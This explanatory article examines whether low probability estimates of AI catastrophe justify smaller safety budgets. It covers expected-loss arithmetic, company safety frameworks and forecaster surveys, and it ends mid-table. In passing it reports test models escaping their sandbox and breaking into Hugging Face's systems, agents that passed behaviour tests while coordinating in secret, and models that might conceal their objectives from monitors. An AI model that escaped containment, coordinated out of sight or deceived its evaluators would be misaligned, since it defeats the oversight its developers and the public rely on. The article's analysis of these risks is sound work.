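# Low-probability forecasts as a reason not to spend on AI safety

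## What is the low-probability argument against AI safety spending?

The low-probability argument is that a harm from AI is unlikely, so we don't need to spend on preventing it, or can wait to do so. The harm may be anything from criminals attacking a power grid with the help of a stolen model to humans permanently losing control of AI systems. Safety spending means the money, staff and computing power used to make such harms less likely, including by securing AI systems against theft and misuse. Companies and governments use the argument, usually when they set a budget.

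An AI company can use its chips to serve customers, train stronger models or run safety experiments. As the economist Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, computing power used for safety is unavailable for the other two. Somebody has to decide how much safety work is enough, and it would be odd to ignore the probability of the harm in that decision.

### The argument and its four forms

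Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm is unlikely.
2. A harm this unlikely does not justify the cost of preventing it, at least for now.
3. So we need not spend on preventing it, or not yet.

Most public debate is about the first premise. The second often goes unstated, though the conclusion depends on it just as much, and many people accept the first premise but not the conclusion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week project in 2023 that brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven skeptics. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. At the end of the project, the median skeptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. Yet one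 skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

People defend the second premise in four different ways, and a good reply to one of them may miss the others entirely.

The **cost-benefit form** of the argument is that prevention costs more than its expected benefit. People who argue this way accept that unlikely harms can matter, so a larger potential loss or a cheaper safety measure could reverse their conclusion. Governments routinely make this kind of comparison. US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*.

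In the **threshold form** of the argument, some probabilities are so small that a sensible person treats them as zero. A larger possible loss then can't change the decision about whether to spend.

In the **uncertainty form** of the argument, the estimate is too unreliable to act on. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest statement of this premise in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster could justify a probability from past cases, as car insurers do, or from a trusted model of the process, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. Neither is available for extinction by AI, they argue, so forecasters are left with personal judgment, and they regard the resulting numbers as guesses. They oppose restrictions on AI development but favour government policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.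 They also limit their objection to public policy and allow that forecasts may be useful to companies, so their essay is weaker support for a small corporate safety budget than its title might suggest. The uncertainty form also has an internal problem, because someone who thinks nobody can estimate the probability has no basis for calling it low.

The **waiting form** of the argument is that better evidence will come, so spending can wait until it does. The skeptics in the 2023 exercise held a similar view. Rosenberg and colleagues found that theoretical arguments for AI risk rarely changed the skeptics' minds, but that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would. The think tank IFP proposes a disciplined version of this approach for AI systems that do AI research, which is to decide now which activities would pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and push companies to reallocate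 resources if an activity crosses one. Without such thresholds, people can keep postponing the spending indefinitely.

In conversation, people switch from one form of the argument to another. For example, a manager may start with a cost-benefit calculation, hear that the loss could be fifty times larger, and reply that nobody can know such things. The manager is now using the uncertainty form, which also counts against the original calculation.

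### Probability, expected loss and break-even

In this debate, a probability is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a forecaster expects an event, on a scale from 0 to 1, given what they know. Forecasters can't count past AI catastrophes the way insurers count car crashes, so two well-informed people can hold different probabilities without either having made an arithmetic mistake.

Having little evidence that an event will happen doesn't make it improbable. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But you know of only one star, so all you can be certain of is that the chance is at least 1 in 6, and it could be as high as 4 in 6 if every unseen side has a star. A budget officer who says "we have almost no evidence that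 this will happen" is reporting something like the 1 in 6, which doesn't justify five-sixths confidence that it won't happen.

The *expected loss* from an event is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. A 10% chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $100,000. The definition uses an average because events that fit the same description can cause enormously different losses.

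Safety spending rarely removes the whole expected loss. What it buys is a cut in the chance:

*expected benefit = (chance without the programme − chance with the programme) × average loss*

In Gan's model of a lab during a period of very fast AI progress, extra safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% under a more pessimistic starting assumption. The cost of the work should be weighed against these reductions of 11 and 24 percentage points. A small risk may be well worth reducing if the remedy is cheap, but even a large risk is no reason to fund a useless programme if nobody knows how to reduce that risk.

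These scenario figures are based on other people's risk judgments, and the effect of safety work is as hard to estimate as the danger. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), notes that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes.

The *break-even probability* is the probability at which the expected benefit of a safety measure equals its cost:

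*break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of the chance removed × average loss)*

The argument is appealing because it requires only an upper bound on the probability of an AI catastrophe, which is somewhat easier to judge than the probability itself. A decision-maker who cannot say whether the chance is 0.1% or 0.3% may still be confident that it is below 1%.

### The example memo

The following memo is invented, and its numbers are round so that a reader can change one and see what happens to the rest.

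A company is considering a five-year safety programme that costs $200 million. The programme would cut by one fifth the chance of an event that costs $100 billion on average. The memo's author puts that chance, without the programme, at 0.1% over the five years. The sum then runs:

- expected loss without the programme: 0.1% × $100 billion = $100 million
- cut in the chance: one fifth of 0.1% = 0.02 percentage points
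- expected benefit: 0.02% × $100 billion = $20 million
- cost: $200 million

The author recommends against the programme, and given these inputs, the recommendation is right. The company would get back ten cents in expected benefit for each dollar it spent. Even a programme that removed the danger entirely would be worth only $100 million, half its cost.

The break-even probability is $200 million divided by one fifth of $100 billion, which is 1%. The advice would therefore still be right if the true probability were five times the author's estimate. At ten times the estimate, the programme would just pay for itself.

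The memo does not show that the company should spend nothing. If an engineer proposed a $10 million measure that would also cut the chance by one fifth, its break-even probability would be 0.05%, so the memo's own estimate of 0.1% would justify it. The event is equally unlikely in both proposals, so its low probability cannot determine the budget without the cost, the loss and the size of the cut in probability. How far to reduce spending is a separate economic question.

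Before anyone argues about whether 0.1% is correct, there are two mistakes to rule out.

### Mixed time spans

A probability without a period attached is unusable. Forecasters give figures for a year, for the next five years, or for the rest of the century, and in a budget discussion the period easily drops off. If the danger stays constant, the conversion is:

*chance over n periods = 1 − (1 − chance in one period)ⁿ*

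The economist Howard Kunreuther, speaking about flood insurance in Carrier Management (2015), gave the standard example. A house with a 1-in-100 chance of flooding each year has a better than 1-in-5 chance of flooding at least once in 25 years; the formula gives 22%. In Gan's monthly version, a constant 1% monthly risk comes to about 11% over a year. For small chances and short periods, multiplying the chance by the number of months or years is close enough.

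Here is what happens to the example memo if the author copies "0.1%" from a forecast and loses track of its period:

| What the 0.1% referred to | Chance over five years | Expected benefit of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.8% | $1.2 billion |
| One year | 0.5% | $100 million |
| Five years | 0.1% | $20 million |
| A century | 0.005% | $1 million |

The benefit varies by a factor of more than a thousand, and in the top row the programme is a bargain.

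The mistake can also exaggerate a danger. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as an example, a legal cap of 1% existential risk per AI company per month, and sets it beside the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. The cap looks ten million times higher than the aviation limit. But a month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is roughly 1 in 73,000 per hour, or about 14,000 times the aviation limit. That is still a very large risk to permit, since three companies that each ran at the cap for eighteen months would together create about a 42% chance of catastrophe.

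Official limits on risk use different units. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* collects some of these limits, including lifetime cancer risks and hourly failure rates. The strictest grade of one international electronics standard allows one failure in 10,000 uses for equipment that operates rarely, and one dangerous failure in 100 million hours for equipment that operates constantly. Anyone who uses one of these limits as a benchmark has to convert it first.

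The formula assumes a constant danger, which is doubtful for AI. The skeptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, but they gave 30% for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the human population and very low well-being. At a constant rate, the 0.12% risk would grow to only about 1.5% over a thousand years, so most of the 30% must come from the additional harms, a danger that grows later, or both. Quoting either figure as "the skeptics' estimate" without giving the event and period would be misleading. For a five-year budget, a forecast for those five years is better than a century figure divided by twenty.

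Even then, the right period is the one over which the programme protects people, which may be longer than the period of spending. If the example programme's effects lasted twenty years and the level of danger stayed the same, the relevant chance would be about 0.4% and the benefit about $80 million. The memo's recommendation would still hold, but by a much smaller margin.

### Forecasts that already assume the safety work

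A forecast can be low because the forecaster expects people to prevent the harm. Citing such a forecast as a reason not to prevent the harm is circular.

A reader's comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates the problem using an asteroid. If astronomers found a large one heading for Earth, governments would probably try to deflect it, and they might succeed. An estimate of extinction risk that takes this response into account is lower than one that leaves it out. If everyone were certain that the deflection would work, the estimate would fall to about zero. It would be absurd to conclude from this that deflection is unnecessary, because the estimate is near zero only on the assumption that governments will carry it out.

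AI forecasts often contain an assumption about how society will respond to the danger. Rosenberg and colleagues list expectations about how well society will respond among the main sources of disagreement between their two groups. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts during the project, three of them because politicians and ordinary people had begun to take the danger more seriously after GPT-4 came out. If a government treated the lower numbers as grounds for giving the danger less attention, it would remove the reason those three forecasts fell. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem in its worked example by giving a separate figure for each policy: a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and around 40% under a strict safety regime.

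How much the error matters depends on how much safety work the forecasters assumed would be done. If they assumed that the company would run the programme, the memo's 0.1% is the chance with the programme, and the chance without it is 0.125%. The expected benefit then rises from $20 million to $25 million, which doesn't change the memo's advice. But if they assumed a large effort across the whole industry that removes 95% of the danger, the chance without that effort would be 2%, and the effort as a whole would avoid $1.9 billion in expected losses. A company that cancels its share because of the 0.1% forecast is relying on its competitors not to cancel theirs for the same reason.

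The same commenter doubted that AI risk has a clean "no prevention" baseline, since companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions, and concluded that probabilities are useless here. That goes too far for a budget decision. The memo's author needs two forecasts for the same five years, one in which the company runs the programme and one in which it doesn't. Both should include the safety work the author expects from everyone else, so there is no need to imagine a world without any.

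## How do AI companies and governments use low risk estimates when they decide what to spend?

It is hard to find a company or government that has publicly defended a small safety budget with a calculation like the example memo's. Findings of low risk affect safety work mostly through companies' safety frameworks, which let a company postpone some expensive safeguards if it finds that a model is not yet dangerous. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, weakened its safety commitments in February 2026, it gave reasons other than low risk, chiefly competition.

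### What AI companies report spending

Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. It published the estimate in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Research led by AI systems took about 12% in the same week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

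The 6% is a share of research computing in a single week, so it leaves out the chips that serve paying customers. Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A large safety team can use few chips, so the share may understate the company's effort.

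The amount could still be large in dollars. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If all of that had gone to research and development, 6% would be about $600 million for the quarter. The true amount is lower because much of the computing serves customers, though salaries would add to it. By comparison, the programme in the example memo costs $40 million a year.

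OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published a much higher figure, but it applies only to the work being monitored. In August 2026 the company introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the computing needed for whatever it covers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra computing. Monitoring would take one sixth of OpenAI's total computing (20 parts in 120) if the system covered all of the company's work, but only about 2% if it covered a tenth. We therefore can't use the 20% figure to tell whether OpenAI spends more on safety than Anthropic does.

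Anthropic also runs monitors, and one of its results shows how a tiny rate can mislead someone setting a budget. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 a real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of the actions that AI agents tried to take on Anthropic's systems. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor blocked over 20,000 of them. Some of those were presumably false alarms, but budget planners still need to convert a rate per action before they use it, just as they do with a monthly risk.

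### How a low-risk verdict postpones safeguards

A safety framework is a company's published plan for matching its safeguards to the danger its models pose. Anthropic (2023) published the first one, which it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks. The original version worked roughly like this:

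1. Anthropic named capabilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon.
2. It tested its models for those capabilities.
3. If a model reached one of the thresholds, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards in place, and to pause development and deployment if it didn't.
4. If no model reached a threshold, the existing safeguards were enough for the time being.

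A low-risk verdict saves the company money at the fourth step. The company asks whether a model can do a particular thing, and if the answer is no, it postpones the next tier of safeguards. Nobody multiplies a probability by a loss or compares the result with a cost. This is the low-probability argument for waiting, with a set condition for ending the wait, which makes it much more disciplined than the memo.

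Anthropic has also used judgments of low risk to excuse gaps in its testing. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one field had not been designed to establish a safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. On the missing margin, it reasoned that models were improving smoothly enough for rough predictions to be enough for now, though numerical ones might become necessary later. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, but it did this to avoid rushed, lower-quality work, not because it judged the risk to be low.

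One of Anthropic's thresholds was for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write a detailed case that it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It published a risk report on the model anyway, because it had earlier promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

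Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed that threshold. Williams and Freund describe the new threshold as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic no longer promises the detailed case, though its regular risk reports may include some of the same material. Anthropic published broader reasons for the rewrite, discussed below, but a reader could suspect that it moved the threshold as its models got close to it.

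### What "very low" risk means in Anthropic's 2025 report

Anthropic's best-known low-risk verdict comes from a practice run for that kind of detailed case, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

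Their evidence mainly concerned Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they began writing. They were moderately confident that it had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They didn't think those two points were enough, so they also examined each of the most plausible routes to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and an internal Anthropic team then reviewed the work with access to unpublished evidence. Both agreed with the assessed level of risk but had doubts about parts of the argument and the evidence.

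The report's verdict of "very low" risk gives little support for a smaller safety budget. Bowman and colleagues reached it with Anthropic's existing safeguards in place, so citing it as a reason to remove those safeguards would be circular. They also gave no number. One reader might take "very low" to mean 0.01% and another 2%, and these fall on either side of the 1% chance at which the example memo's programme breaks even. Anthropic did not respond to the verdict by doing less, and partly because of what the team learned while writing the report, it changed how it trains its models to make their reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

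Outside reviewers have since had considerable access to Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the company's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages that the public cannot read, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But readers can't always follow the reviewers' reasoning. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because the details, it said, could speed up other AI developers. That concern is sensible, but it means that anyone who relies on the conclusions in a budget decision is trusting METR's judgment of evidence that, by METR's own account, often had several plausible interpretations.

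### Why Anthropic weakened its commitments

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it lacked such measures. The company dropped that language in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February.

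Anthropic's main reason, according to Williams and Freund, was competition. The overall danger depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic paused to build safeguards and its rivals didn't, it would fall behind, lose its ability to do safety research and leave less careful companies in front. Anthropic also said that the old thresholds had created a bad incentive not to declare that a model had reached one, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

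Cost and feasibility also affect Anthropic's security rules. The think tank RAND grades how well a company can protect its models from theft, and its Level 4 is meant to stop state-backed attackers. Anthropic now recommends Level 4 for the whole industry but no longer commits to meeting it on its own. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's rules, stressed how much work the company's existing protections had taken and argued that no one can currently reach Level 5, the next grade up.

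None of this is a claim that catastrophe is unlikely. The competition argument would make little sense if the danger were negligible, because nobody would need a careful company to be in the lead.

A low estimate may have contributed to one smaller change. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risk categories, along with references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. The company did not explain why, but Williams and Freund speculate that it may have come to think these risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe.

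The old policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in some circumstances, so the rewrite is less of a retreat than it first looks. The 2023 version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones. In version 3.0, the company didn't lower any safeguard already in place. It promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor that developed better safeguards at a similar cost, and to publish a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new version at first and became more positive, though they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risk. The biggest change is that a finding of unacceptable risk, which was supposed to stop development under the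 old policy, no longer has to. Anthropic could now publish the finding, explain why it was going ahead and continue. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

An earlier amendment is harder to classify. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that it was about to need for its more capable models. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people with inside access who work for a foreign government. The amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the company could meet the standard without being able to stop one from stealing a model.

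Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision in its notice and referred readers to a changelog for the details. The notice contains no estimate of how likely insider theft is, so it isn't enough to show that Anthropic relied on the low-probability argument. But a company can save as much money by narrowing a standard as by declaring a threat improbable, and it doesn't have to defend a probability when it narrows the standard.

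### OpenAI's pause and the "cannot rule out" test

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on an unreleased model called Astra because it could not "rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). "Critical" is a danger threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. Astra had done very well on internal tests of hacking ability early that month. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), the worry was that Astra might find unknown software flaws and build attacks on them without human help.

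OpenAI paused some work on the model and delayed its wider release. It also stopped, for two weeks, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the models it planned to release next. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and to attack them as an intruder might. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

When evidence is weak, a company that acts only on proof of danger can carry on, while one that uses a "cannot rule out" test has reason to stop. If testing leaves a 5% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, the two companies will act differently even though they agree on the probability. A company using the "cannot rule out" test therefore can't decide against spending on safety just because the danger is unlikely. But nobody can rule out anything completely, so the company must be willing to ignore some level of doubt. If it doesn't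 publish that level, outsiders can't tell whether it is applying the test consistently.

The test also covers only what a model can do, which is one part of the risk. OpenAI could have thought that Astra probably had critical abilities and still expected no disaster, because it trusted its safeguards. So the pause doesn't show that OpenAI thought the chance of catastrophe was high.

The test was not the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites an incident in July, when some models that the company was testing for hacking skills escaped from their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Astra wasn't involved. We can't know how OpenAI would have responded to the test results if the break-in hadn't happened a few weeks earlier.

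Constantin notes that Anthropic said at the time that it didn't need to slow down. By mid-September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to do so. The pause doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much commercially. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives how impressive Astra was as one possible reason Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter.

### Jensen Huang, Donald Trump and public dismissals of the risk

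Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS in September 2026, "There is a 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world," referring to 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He also called fears about AI a "distraction" that is "not grounded on science" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

Only a probability of zero can rule out spending without any information about cost or loss, because it isn't worth paying to prevent an event that cannot happen. But Huang's zero covers only the end of the world, and only through 2030, a period of about four years. He didn't use it to argue against safety spending. In the same interview he called concerns about AI safety legitimate and said AI companies should put engineering resources into safety and verification. He wanted the industry to go "as fast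 as we can, but not faster than we should". Some weeks earlier, he had said AI labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

Huang opposed frightening the public and writing new laws before holding companies to the existing ones. He suspected that the companies issuing the warnings wanted relief from those existing laws. His company supplies much of the AI industry's hardware, so a slowdown could hurt its sales. His estimate could still be right, but that interest is a reason to check it against other people's.

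Governments have made similar statements. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 both the US president and Chinese authorities dismissed the warnings as fearmongering. But President Trump's stated case against more regulation didn't depend on a probability. He said that existing criminal and civil law could deal with concerns about AI, that the United States was ahead of China, and "I'm not going to stifle growth". Hong also reports that he announced an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force and promised to appoint an AI "czar", but didn't name the czar or give a date for either. A much higher estimate of the danger might have changed his mind, but it wouldn't have answered most of his argument, which is about the economic cost of regulation and who would win the race with China.

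### High stated risks and modest spending

If low estimates were the main cause of small safety budgets, the companies that consider AI most dangerous should be spending the most on safety. This is hard to test because the companies rarely put a number on the danger. At a New York City Council hearing on a package of AI bills on 5 October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk is, according to *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026).

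Former employees spoke more openly. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the council that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. These witnesses had left their companies, in two cases in protest, so they aren't a fair sample of what AI researchers think.

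Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told the council that the AI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had received reasonable-looking scores on tests of whether they behaved as intended. He said the agents had nevertheless coordinated in secret, and that OpenAI took days to find out. If he is right, the kind of reassuring test result that lets a company postpone safeguards can be badly wrong.

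A company that stays silent at a hearing may still think the danger is serious. Three weeks after the hearing, Anthropic's share-offering prospectus became public. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Anthropic also warned that as its models get better at concealing their objectives, it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

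Mowshowitz read the same filing and thought that Anthropic had played down the danger. He complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Both readings can be right, because a company has to warn investors in its prospectus about what could go wrong, but also has reason to sound like a normal business if it wants to sell shares. In either case, the memo shouldn't list a risk factor as a probability.

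Amodei's figure is a probability, but he gives no time period for it. If the example memo used 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, instead of 0.1%, the programme's expected benefit would rise from $20 million to $2 billion, ten times its cost. Anthropic's leaders hold roughly this view, and the company devotes about 6% of its research computing to safety, a share that a low risk estimate can't explain.

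Part of the explanation may be how Amodei uses the estimate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how people build the technology, and that the right choices can make it very small. So his low forecast assumes the safety work, and he offers it as a reason to continue building AI, not as a reason to spend less on safety. He thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology could do so much good. But he wants the industry to slow down, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

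A company that believes the danger is high can still have reasons to keep safety's share at 6%. Its safety teams may have all the chips they can use but too few good ideas or good researchers. It may also expect that moving more computing away from its products would let a less careful rival take the lead. A less flattering explanation is that most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company and so would not appear in its accounts. The published share doesn't show which of these explanations apply. As Gan noted, nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes, so nobody can say what Anthropic would gain by raising its 6% to 7%.

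## How reliable are the low forecasts of AI catastrophe?

AI companies rarely estimate the probability of catastrophe, so a manager who wants a number for a budget memo has to get it from forecasters. Probably the best-known low estimates come from a 2022 tournament. The people who made them went on to underestimate how fast AI would improve. That is a reason to distrust their low estimates, but a weaker one than it looks, because a forecaster can be wrong about what AI will be able to do and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

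### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them in writing and tried to persuade one another. They stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

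The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to score forecasts, so on long-range questions it tried rewarding people for predicting what the other participants would say and for writing explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The first method should encourage accuracy if careful work brings everyone closer to the truth, because the truth is then also the best guess at what the others will say. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works for AI. They think there is too little evidence for extra effort to help, and that the published medians now give future participants an easy answer to copy.

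The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Forecasts also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though the institute paid them to persuade each other. The format may be part of the reason. In comments on the announcement, one participant described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and another doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects adequately in written comment threads.

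But the smaller, eight-week project in 2023 did no better. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median forecast was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the skeptics. The two sides looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point.

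### Newer surveys and panels

A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts supersedes the 2022 figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

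AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers and published the results in September 2026. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports that over half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, and that 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The first figure may not be a sharp rise from 2023, when between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a chance of about 10% or more, depending on the question's wording, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*.

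The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report, covered 339 experts. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel for two forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. One assumed that AI progress is slow up to 2030 and AI remains a capable assistant. The other assumed that AI soon matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The last four rows of this table show the results, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

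| Who answered | Event | Median chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | at least 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people killed by 2030, slow progress | 0.08% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people killed by 2030, rapid progress | 1% |
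| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people killed by 2100, slow progress | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people killed by 2100, rapid progress | 10% |

The rows don't form a trend, because the events and the people differ. There is also no proper weight for combining the slow and rapid forecasts, so one can say only that the overall figure for 2100 probably lies between 2% and 10%. An early LEAP report seemed to supply a weight by giving rapid progress a 23% probability, but the Forecasting Research Institute later corrected this, as a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* explains. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like the rapid scenario.

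The highest estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three anonymous rounds in late 2025. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the risks if business continued as usual, and above 5% for all 24 even with practical countermeasures. The threshold for a catastrophe was more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction. Severe damage to democracy or privacy also counted, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

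These figures are hard to believse when taken together. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The risks overlap, so the true total would be lower, but it would still be hard to reconcile with LEAP, whose median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. At a constant rate, that is about 18% over five years, even though LEAP's threshold for deaths is far lower. People who rate two dozen risks one at a time may not check the total their answers imply.

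Forecasts also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a version of the AI Impacts question before a talk on the subject. The median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median, presumably in large part because people worried about AI go to talks about AI risk.

Other critics object to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the AI Impacts wording inflates the answers. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let researchers state their concerns in their own words, and most wrote about more immediate social harms. That is good evidence of what concerns researchers, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because someone can worry mainly about discrimination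 and still answer 5% when asked about extinction.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked short-range questions, and by mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. On AI, both groups had expected much slower progress. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

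| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
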